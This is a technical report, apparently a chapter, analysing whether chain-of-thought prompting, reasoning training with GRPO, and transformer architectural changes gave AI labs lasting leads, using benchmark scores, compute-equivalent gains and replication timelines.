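Kurtulush tested two of the same models on GSM8K as Pushkin and colleagues did. Comparing their results with Kojima's for GPT-3 separates the benefit of writing out reasoning steps from the benefit of prompting for them. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Model | No room for steps | Question alone | With "Let's think step by step" |
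|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2022) | 10.4 | Not comparable | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8 | 67.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.1 | 88.6 | 90.9 |

The studies used different prompts and samples of questions, which could explain small differences between columns, but the main contrast is far too large to explain this way. Qwen2.5 scores about 65 points lower when it can't write steps, but asking for steps adds only about two points because it writes them anyway. Llama 3.1, which has less training in mathematics, gains 14 points when asked for steps. Without that request, it sometimes gives an answer first and then justifies it. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it began with the wrong answer, 16 litres, reached the correct 15 partway through, and then went back to 16.

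All these models are well behind the frontier of late 2026. Frontier labs now train their models heavily to reason, so the instruction probably adds even less to current frontier models.

### Could the method give one lab a lead?

Chain-of-thought prompting brought a large gain on some tasks, but Google couldn't keep the method to itself once it published the paper, which included the full prompts. Anyone could paste them into any model. On GSM8K, Google's method reached 63.1% with OpenAI's Codex, against 56.9% with the largest PaLM, Google's own model. Kojima's team, led from the University of Tokyo, didn't need a large model of its own to improve on the technique, because it ran its GPT-3 experiments through OpenAI's public interface.

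Secrecy might have given Google some lead time. If the gain had been ninefold on every task and a rival's effective compute grew 12.3-fold a year, the lead-time formula would give 10 to 11 months. This overstates the likely lead, since the gain was much smaller outside mathematics and symbolic tasks. Other researchers were also close to the same idea. As Kojima and colleagues acknowledge, Reynolds and McDonell had already tried the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on simple arithmetic in 2021. That prompt scores 72.2% on MultiArith, 6.5 points below Kojima's.

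Chain-of-thought prompting widened the gap between labs that had large models and those that didn't, but it didn't separate the leaders from one another. It increased the largest PaLM's lead over the smallest on GSM8K from 13 points to 53. In 2022, a company with only an 8-billion-parameter model could copy the prompt and gain nothing, while Google and OpenAI both gained a great deal. The technique also can't explain GPT-4's long lead, because every rival had been free to use it for 14 months when GPT-4 came out.

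Large models' advantage in using chain-of-thought prompting has also shrunk. The textbook chapter *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the method works in ever smaller models as developers fine-tune them for it. In 2022, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM model did slightly worse with a chain of thought. Llama 3.1 8B is the same size, but with Kojima's sentence it solves 81.4% of GSM8K, far more than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM did. Some of that improvement may come from training on similar problems, since GSM8K has been public since 2021. Still, a small developer can now use chain-of-thought prompting to get results that the largest models could not get in 2022.

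## Did training models to reason give OpenAI a lasting lead?

Training models to reason did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. It improved results on mathematics and science tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, a very large gain for one method. But rivals matched each of OpenAI's first reasoning models within about four months.

Reasoning training is a better test than chain-of-thought prompting of whether a single method can give a lab a decisive lead. Google published its chain-of-thought prompts, so every lab could use them immediately. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1-preview when it released the model in September 2024, so rivals had to work out a method for themselves.

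### How does reasoning training work?

The most detailed public account comes from DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it to reason with reinforcement learning alone. They called the result R1-Zero. The training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes 16 separate answers to the same problem, each with its own chain of thought. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
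2. A program checks the final answers. In mathematics, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. For programming problems, it runs the code on test cases. The model also earns a reward for keeping its reasoning and its answer in the required format.
3. The training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

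The reward depends only on the final answer, so a chain of thought that starts badly and then corrects itself gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the right answer.

DeepSeek's algorithm for the last two steps is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It gives each attempt i a relative advantage, A, based on its reward, r:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

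Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. Without the format reward, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. If 12 of the 16 are correct, a correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.58 and a wrong one has −1.73. A correct attempt therefore changes the model more when correct attempts are rare.

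If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Very hard problems are therefore nearly useless for training. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of 16 attempts will include a correct answer only about 15% of the time.

The algorithm then changes the parameters to increase this quantity, averaged over the group:

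min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D

Here ρ_i is the probability of attempt i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρ_i increases the objective when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative. The clip function removes the incentive to change a probability too far in one update, and ε sets the limit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Some later researchers omit the penalty but still compare attempts within the group, as in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

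DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million in total. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common, though DeepSeek hadn't shown it any examples of this behaviour during the reinforcement learning. Part of the gain came from longer answers, as accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200.

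R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added example chains of thought, further fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning. These additions made R1 far more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but raised the AIME score only to 79.8%. Nearly all the gain in mathematics had come from the simple procedure above.

GRPO was neither new nor essential. DeepSeek first published it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. Its main attraction is that it takes less compute. The usual algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate how well an attempt should score. GRPO instead uses the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. When Guo and colleagues compared the two on mathematics problems, PPO with its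 usual settings did much worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

The early results also looked modest. In DeepSeekMath, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. That experiment limited answers to 1,024 tokens and scored them with a trained model rather than an exact check. R1-Zero had a far larger base model and a reliable checker, and it allowed answers at least 32 times as long. A lab that had read the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper knew the algorithm but not how well it would work under R1-Zero's conditions.

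### How large was the gain?

Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain by comparing o1 with GPT-4o, the model o1 was probably built on. It fitted an S-shaped curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a benchmark. It then used the curve to estimate how much training compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute.

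On GPQA Diamond, the set of doctoral-level science questions, the gain was about ninefold. If OpenAI trained GPT-4o with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, an ordinary model would have needed about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to do as well as o1. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to GPT-4o's training compute.

Epoch AI repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

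Some of this gain comes from training and some from the extra computation the model uses for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes it possible to roughly separate the two, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI found that they contributed about equally. Because the gains multiply, each would account for about a 3.2-fold gain if the total were tenfold.

This split probably overstates the gain from training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet generates two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain attributed to training comes from test-time compute. Turning extended thinking on multiplies the number of tokens by another 10 to 20.

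But extra tokens do little for a model that hasn't learned to use them. Guo and colleagues tested R1 and GPT-4o on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. Taking the most common of 16 answers from GPT-4o used more tokens than R1 did, yet it barely raised the score. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, but it suggests that a rival couldn't have matched o1 just by having an ordinary model generate more tokens.

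Training models to reason improved results on most benchmarks, but unevenly. On about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI could compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, the average improvement was essentially zero, and on most of the others it was more than five percentage points. Results improved greatly in mathematics but hardly at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. One likely reason is that a program can easily check a mathematical answer, which makes mathematics easier to train for. Benchmarks also contain a disproportionate number of easily checked tasks, so the share of tasks with no gain is probably higher in ordinary work than in Epoch AI's sample.

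The exact figure of 10 is uncertain for several reasons. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include improvements other than reasoning training. Epoch AI had few models to fit its curves to, and some may have been trained on the test questions. The curves also omit pretraining improvements between successive GPT models, which could make the estimate too low. For the largest gains, the hypothetical training run might need more text than exists.

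ECI scores give a cruder check across many benchmarks. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o1 scores 13 points above the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 7.5 points above the last Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 scores 6.6 points above DeepSeek-V3. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year, so even the smallest of these differences is more than a year of their progress. The R1 figure may be too low, because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an early version of R1.

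### Did reasoning training speed up progress?

The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year on the ECI, more than twice the rate for non-reasoning models. If reasoning training caused the difference, it has been worth much more than the initial jump. But it doesn't put any one leading lab ahead if they all improve faster.

The comparison can't show how much of the faster rate comes from reasoning. The non-reasoning trend ends with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. The 14-point rate therefore also includes the effects of labs' other improvements from then on, including those in pretraining, data and compute.

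The acceleration may also have begun before the first reasoning model, o1-preview. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for the date when the best ECI score began to rise faster, without sorting models by type. The best fit was 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, and the 90% interval, from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, also ends before its release. Data from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, put the acceleration in October 2024, which fits the reasoning explanation much better.

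The April date may partly reflect how Epoch AI fitted the lines, because it required the slower and faster trends to meet. When the trend line for reasoning models began in September 2024, it was nearly 5 points above the non-reasoning one. Lines that have to meet can only fit a jump like that if the faster trend starts earlier. If the two trends in Epoch AI's newer analysis are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, when there were no public reasoning models.

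Something else may still have sped up progress that spring, so the jump in scores between closely related models, such as V3 and R1, is stronger evidence for the value of reasoning training than the change in the overall trend.

### How quickly did rivals match o1?

The table shows the main releases, with scores from Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

| Model | Company | Release | Days after o1-preview | ECI (90% range) |
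|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 (132.2–139.3) |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 131 | 136.2 (131.1–139.1) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |
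| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 200 | 144.6 (142.6–147.3) |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |

R1 passed o1-preview after 130 days. It came out 34 days after the full o1 but scored about three points lower, and their ranges don't quite overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of the full o1 after 69 days, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 after 104. The first open-weight model to pass o1 was a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 in July 2025, after 220 days.

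R1's reputation for matching o1 comes mostly from mathematics and programming, the kind of ability that reasoning training improves most. Guo and colleagues report scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on the 2024 AIME, and nearly equal ratings on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. R1 did worse on questions about obscure facts, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%.

OpenAI might have stayed ahead for around a year if no other lab had learned to train models to reason. By the lead-time formula, a tenfold secret gain is worth about 11 months. On the ECI, non-reasoning models would have reached o1's score around April 2026 if their trend had continued, nearly 16 months after o1's release. Both estimates are rough, but they are several times as long as the three and a half months that Google DeepMind took, so replication removed most of the potential lead.

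OpenAI spent most of the next year in first place anyway, but its main rivals now had reasoning models of their own.

DeepSeek also had far less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including 3.3 × 10²⁴ for pretraining. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added less than 20% to GPT-4o's training compute, o1 took roughly 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about ten times as much as R1. This figure is speculative. Epoch AI inferred GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores, so any advantage in OpenAI's technique would wrongly appear as extra compute.

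The reasoning stage was cheap for a lab that already had a strong base model. Guo and colleagues report 147,000 hours of GPU time for R1-Zero, R1 and their training data, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is about 5% of the GPU time DeepSeek used to train V3. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments, including trial runs on a smaller model. An earlier estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter put the reinforcement learning at about $1 million, still far less than the tens of millions of dollars that leading labs often spend on pretraining.

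DeepSeek may also have had a working reasoning model well before January. According to Epoch AI, the version of R1 that helped train V3 was based on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Since V3 came out on 26 December 2024, that early version must have existed within three and a half months of o1-preview's release. Alibaba's Qwen team had also released a preview of a reasoning model by the end of 2024, and it scored 50% on the AIME.

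Did these labs need OpenAI's output to get there? DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's pretraining data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although it says it didn't add them on purpose. To check whether this mattered, Guo and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was public. Its AIME score reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The method therefore works without examples from o1, though this experiment can't show how much OpenAI's answers helped R1 itself. (Labs can also copy a reasoning model by distillation, which a later section covers.)

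### Does the training create new abilities?

Reasoning training might teach a model to solve problems it could never solve before, or it might make the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach after pretraining. Which of these is true affects how easily a rival can copy the result.

To test whether reasoning training lets a model solve new problems, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 47% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts and a 92% chance within 256. If the base model can eventually solve everything that the trained model solves, the training has mainly made the model more reliable.

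In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model favour solutions it could already produce, and narrows the range of problems it can solve.

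Researchers at NVIDIA disagreed. In the ProRL project, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on a wider variety of tasks. It learned to solve some problems that its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. The starting model was already a reasoning model trained on R1's answers, so the result doesn't show that extended reinforcement learning would do the same for an ordinary pretrained model.

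The many-attempts test also has a weakness. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning. And solving a problem once in 256 attempts isn't much use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

DeepSeek's experiments suggest that how much reinforcement learning helps depends heavily on the base model. Guo and colleagues first tried it on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and their answers became longer and more repetitive. Only models with 32 billion parameters or more made large gains. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve despite its small size, probably because Alibaba had designed it for mathematics. GRPO needs at least an occasional correct answer to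 reinforce, and a weak base model rarely produces one.

DeepSeek thinks pretrained models already have great potential for complex reasoning, and that unlocking it takes hard problems, a reliable checker and enough compute. It notes that V3's pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked solutions. The evidence from short training runs favours this view, but ProRL suggests it may not hold for longer ones, and frontier labs now train for much longer than DeepSeek did in 2025.

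If reasoning training mainly draws out what the base model can already do, any lab with an equally good base model can catch up quickly once it knows the general method, and the lasting advantage belongs to whoever is best at pretraining. If long training creates new abilities, a rival has to repeat much of that training, and a lab with more compute and better practice problems could gradually build up a lead. DeepSeek's replication of o1 fits the first case better. The lab already had V3 as a base model, and the reasoning stage took only about 12 days of computing.

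### Does the gain grow with scale?

Reasoning training has failed with small base models, so how much it helps depends on scale, at least at the low end of model size. After DeepSeek's training procedure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47% on the AIME and the 671-billion-parameter V3 scored 77.9%. This favoured labs that already had strong models, as chain-of-thought prompting did in 2022, but several companies had base models good enough to benefit.

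## Do small architectural changes make better models?

Most small architectural changes add little when researchers test them under identical conditions. In a 2026 test of 19 newer designs, the best one raised a small model's average score by 0.9 percentage points, and 13 made no detectable difference or made the model worse. Developers report larger gains from designs they adapted themselves, and some changes cut the cost of running a model severalfold. But developers have published the best-documented changes, and rivals have adopted several of them.

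All of these are changes within the transformer. The earlier switch from LSTMs to transformers was a much bigger redesign.

### Which parts of a transformer do researchers change?

A transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

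In attention, each token's vector produces a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with its own key and those of all earlier tokens. A function called softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

output = Σ w_j v_j, where w_j = softmax(q · k_j / √d)

Here q is the token's query, k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the length of a key. If nearly all the weight falls on one token, the model has in effect looked up one earlier word. Each layer runs many of these lookups, called "heads", in parallel.

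The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Normalization keeps the numbers at a steady size, usually just before each part. The common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Finally, a residual connection adds each part's output to its input instead of replacing it:

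x_(l+1) = x_l + F(x_l)

Because of this addition, information from early layers can reach late ones unchanged, which makes deep networks much easier to train.

| Part | Example of a change | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | QK-Norm | Normalizes queries and keys before comparing them |
| Attention | Softpick | Sets small attention weights to exactly zero |
| Feed-forward | SwiGLU | Multiplies the expanded vector by a second, learned signal |
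| Normalization | Sandwich Norm | Normalizes each part's output as well as its input |
| Residual connections | Hyper-connections | Replaces the single running sum with several parallel ones |

Many of these changes take only a few lines of code. Softpick, as defined in a 2026 test, subtracts 1/n from each of n attention weights and sets any negative result to zero. For four tokens with weights of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, it leaves 0.35 on the first and zero on the others.

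### What did the 2021 test find?

By 2021, researchers had proposed dozens of improvements to the transformer, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 variants in one codebase at Google. Most variants didn't meaningfully improve on the baseline, which had 223 million parameters and was trained on about 34 billion tokens.

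A few small changes made better models. SwiGLU reduced the baseline's final loss from 1.838 to 1.789 with no extra computation. RMSNorm, then an alternative to the usual normalization, reduced the baseline's loss to 1.821 and made training 5% faster. The lowest loss, 1.758, came from a mixture-of-experts design with five times as many parameters as the baseline but only about 5% more computation.

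Most of the changes that helped were minor, required more parameters or computation, or were invented in the same codebase. The success of the last group suggests that some gains depend on details of the code. Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new versions for mistakes. The six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct.

The researchers also tried to improve the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly, by tuning it. Its early loss had been 2.40, against 2.18 for the baseline. Of 25 other configurations, only two beat that first result, and the best reached 2.265, still worse than the baseline.

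### What did the 2026 test find?

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with a newer set of changes. They compared 19 modified models with an unmodified baseline, a 1.2-billion-parameter model in the style of Meta's Llama (the paper's count of 20 methods includes the baseline). They trained each version on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings, and the compute per step varied by at most 0.13%. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute.

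They judged each model by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, which cover commonsense questions, reading comprehension and general knowledge. Two runs of the same design can score differently because they start from different random parameters. To measure this noise, Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline three times. It scored 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%, with a mean of 48.29% and a standard deviation of 0.208 points. They then expressed each result as a number of standard deviations from the mean:

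z = (score − 48.29) / 0.208

Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

Testing many changes produces false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, a useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. With 19 useless changes, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by multiplying each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change has no effect) by the number of tests. QK-Norm has a z of 2.51, which gives a p-value of about 0.012. Multiplying that by 19 raises it to 0.23, which is no longer significant.

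The only improvements that remained significant were Softpick and HybridNorm, which moves normalization to after the feed-forward part. Five of the harmful changes also remained significant. Zhao and colleagues then trained 13 of the designs, including the baseline, at 3 billion parameters. The table shows differences from the baseline in percentage points.

| Change | Part | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
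|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Attention | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | Normalization | +0.7 | Failed to train |
| QK-Norm | Attention | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | Attention and feed-forward | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Hyper-connections (reduced version) | Residual | −2.0 | Failed to train |
| Attention residuals | Residual | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| SSMax | Attention | −6.2 | Failed to train |
| Sigmoid attention | Attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

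HybridNorm failed in all three attempts at the larger size, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures to a known weakness of normalizing after the feed-forward part, which lets the numbers in the network vary more with depth.

Even Softpick's gain is less certain than its corrected p-value of 0.00015 implies. That figure is valid only if the noise is known exactly, but the noise was estimated from only three runs. Zhao and colleagues also trained Softpick three times and compared the two sets of runs directly, which gave a p-value of 0.0053. Multiplied by 19, this is about 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Softpick probably still helps a little, since it improved scores on 11 of the 12 benchmarks and stayed ahead at the larger size.

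The results at 3 billion parameters look more encouraging. All seven promising changes that finished training beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, rose from seventh place to first. These gains may grow with scale, but Zhao and colleagues ran the 3-billion-parameter baseline only once, and one unlucky run would make all seven changes look better than they are.

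The 3-billion-parameter baseline used about 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 1.6 points higher. On that basis, Softpick's 0.9-point improvement corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.7. This estimate is probably too high, because the larger baseline trained on no more text than the smaller one, which is an inefficient way to use extra compute. By the lead-time formula, a secret 1.7-fold gain would give a lab a lead of about two and a half months.

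### Why did similar losses hide large drops?

Zhao and colleagues ranked designs by benchmark scores because loss alone can be misleading. Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a function that sets each weight separately, so the weights no longer have to add up to 1. It raised the loss by 2.4%, from 2.489 to 2.547, and lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. SSMax, which sharpens attention as the text gets longer, raised the loss more, by 3.0%, but lowered the score by only 6 points.

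Loss is an average over all tokens, and a model can predict many of them from grammar and the last few words. So it can have a fairly low loss even if it is bad at finding one specific word much earlier in a passage. The LAMBADA benchmark tests this skill, because a model needs the earlier story to predict the last word of each passage. With sigmoid attention, the LAMBADA score fell from 42% to almost zero. Zhao and colleagues think the attention weights had become too spread out to pick out a single token.

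That doesn't fully explain the 16-point drop. The reported losses on the other 11 benchmarks are 3 to 8 points each, so the average drop would be at most 11 points even with LAMBADA included. The reported losses for SSMax on individual benchmarks are also too small to produce its overall drop.

Similarly, in the 2021 test, a design called transparent attention raised the loss by 2% but lowered the score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, from 71.7 to 54.3.

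A lab that looked only at loss would probably still have rejected sigmoid attention and SSMax. An increase of 2.4% is about as large as the improvements that architecture researchers often celebrate. SwiGLU's improvement in 2021, for example, was 2.7%. But the lab would have badly misjudged which design was worst. Attention residuals raised the loss by 13%, over five times as much as sigmoid attention did, but lowered benchmark scores by only 6 points.

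### Was the 2026 test fair to the new designs?

Zhao and colleagues trained every design with the same learning rate and schedule, both conventional for a Llama-style model. This favored the baseline over the new designs, because other people had spent years tuning those settings for models like it. LayerScale, for example, starts by multiplying each part's output by 0.0001 and relies on training to increase that factor. With that learning rate and a short run, the factor may not have had time to grow enough.

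The training runs were short. The 3-billion-parameter models were trained on about eight tokens per parameter, whereas DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 for each parameter it uses to process a given token. The passages were also only 1,024 tokens long, so designs for long texts, such as SSMax, had little chance to help.

Zhao and colleagues reply that tuning each method would bring back the problem they wanted to remove. If researchers try 25 settings for a new design and one for the baseline, the new design may win by luck. The fairest test would give every design the same number of tuning runs, but it would cost many times as much. Their results therefore show how much a lab gains by adding a published change to its existing recipe, not how much the change could add with the best settings.

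If an architectural change works only after careful tuning, a rival can't get the full gain just by reading the paper, so the lab that did the tuning keeps its lead for longer.

### Why do DeepSeek and Moonshot report better results?

Two of the designs that did badly in Zhao's test, hyper-connections and attention residuals, have done well for other developers. Both change the residual connections.

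Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, proposed the first of these at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. Instead of one running vector per token, the network keeps several, usually four. Learned weights control how each layer reads from them, mixes them and writes back to them:

X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

X holds the parallel vectors. A combines them into one input for the layer, C distributes the layer's output among them, and B mixes them with one another. With one vector and all the weights set to 1, this is an ordinary residual connection. The layers stay the same size, so the extra arithmetic is negligible.

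Hyper-connections helped a model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active at a time, reach the same loss 1.8 times as fast. They raised the average accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 62.5% to 63.8%.

The design becomes unstable in larger models because the effects of B multiply from layer to layer. If each layer amplified the signal by 10%, 60 layers would amplify it about 300-fold. In a 27-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek's researchers saw the signal amplified up to 3,000-fold and a sudden jump in training loss.

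To fix this, *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) requires every entry of B to be non-negative and every row and column to sum to 1. Each new vector is then a weighted average of the old ones, so mixing can't amplify the signal. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so this holds however many layers the network has. In practice, DeepSeek's program only approximates the rule, and amplification peaked at a factor of about 1.6.

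The constrained version, mHC, lowered the 27-billion-parameter model's loss by 0.021. The model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.1 to 57.6, compared with 56.7 for the unconstrained version. Training took 6.7% longer. The improvement in loss shrank slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion parameters, so the benefit doesn't seem to grow with scale. The published scores don't include repeated runs, but the 4.5-point gain is far larger than the noise in Zhao's experiments.

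Zhao and colleagues blame scale for the failure of hyper-connections in their tests. They write that the original gains came from a 671-billion-parameter model and that DeepSeek-V3 used the method. Both statements are wrong. Zhu and colleagues' largest language models had 7 billion parameters, and some of their gains came at 1 billion, close to the size Zhao and colleagues tested. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes ordinary residual connections and doesn't list hyper-connections among the model's features. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents mHC as an upgrade to the "conventional residual connections" of DeepSeek's earlier design.

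A likelier explanation is that Zhao and colleagues tested something different. Their codebase couldn't support the full method, so they built a version with two parallel vectors, one a slow-moving average of earlier outputs, and left out the learned mixing. In DeepSeek's tests, the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss. However, *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites findings that models keep most of their quality without the matrix, though those models still had the other parts of the full method. Zhu and colleagues also trained on 500 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as Zhao and colleagues used.

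In a standard transformer, every layer's output is added to a running sum with the same weight. The sum grows with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks, as *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) explains. Moonshot's attention residuals replace the sum with a weighted average, in which each layer uses a learned query to set the weights on earlier layers' outputs. A version that uses less memory groups layers into blocks and weights the blocks instead.

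Moonshot reports gains on the GPQA science questions with a larger mixture-of-experts model. Zhao and colleagues got a poor result with a smaller model without experts, though they say they checked their code line by line against Moonshot's paper. Their formula divides each comparison by √d, about 45 in their model, before applying softmax, but the formula *Depth Memory* (2026) gives for Moonshot's method doesn't. Dividing by 45 makes the weights nearly equal unless the query grows much larger during training. If *Depth Memory* describes the method correctly, this difference could explain part of the poor result, but nobody seems to have tested it.

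At least one other developer has found the method useful. Moonshot published it in March 2026, and by November the 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) was using the block version, with normalization that its developers had adjusted after their own experiments. DeepSeek published its constrained version of hyper-connections 15 months after ByteDance's paper, and four months after that it released a flagship model that used them. Both designs thus seem to work for developers who adapt them, which supports the idea that tuning delays copying.

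### Which changes mainly cut costs?

The largest measured effects of architectural changes are on cost. A lab can use the savings to train a bigger model or let an existing one reason for longer.

A mixture of experts divides the feed-forward part into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of its 256 routed experts per token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are in use for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule, counting only the parameters in use. Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as much compute. The compute-equivalent gain is lower than 18, because the resulting model would probably have been better.

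Other designs reduce the memory that attention uses. As a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which can take up a lot of memory when the text is long. Many models already shrink the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. In Zhao's baseline, 32 heads share eight sets, which cuts the cache to a quarter of its full size. DeepSeek's latent attention instead compresses each token's keys and values into one short vector and stores that. DeepSeek introduced this method in an earlier model, V2, and reports that it performs about as well as standard attention.

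Even with a smaller cache, the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Sparse attention limits the comparisons to a selection of the earlier tokens. Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of computation, but the summary can lose details. Moonshot compromises by using three linear layers for every layer of full attention.

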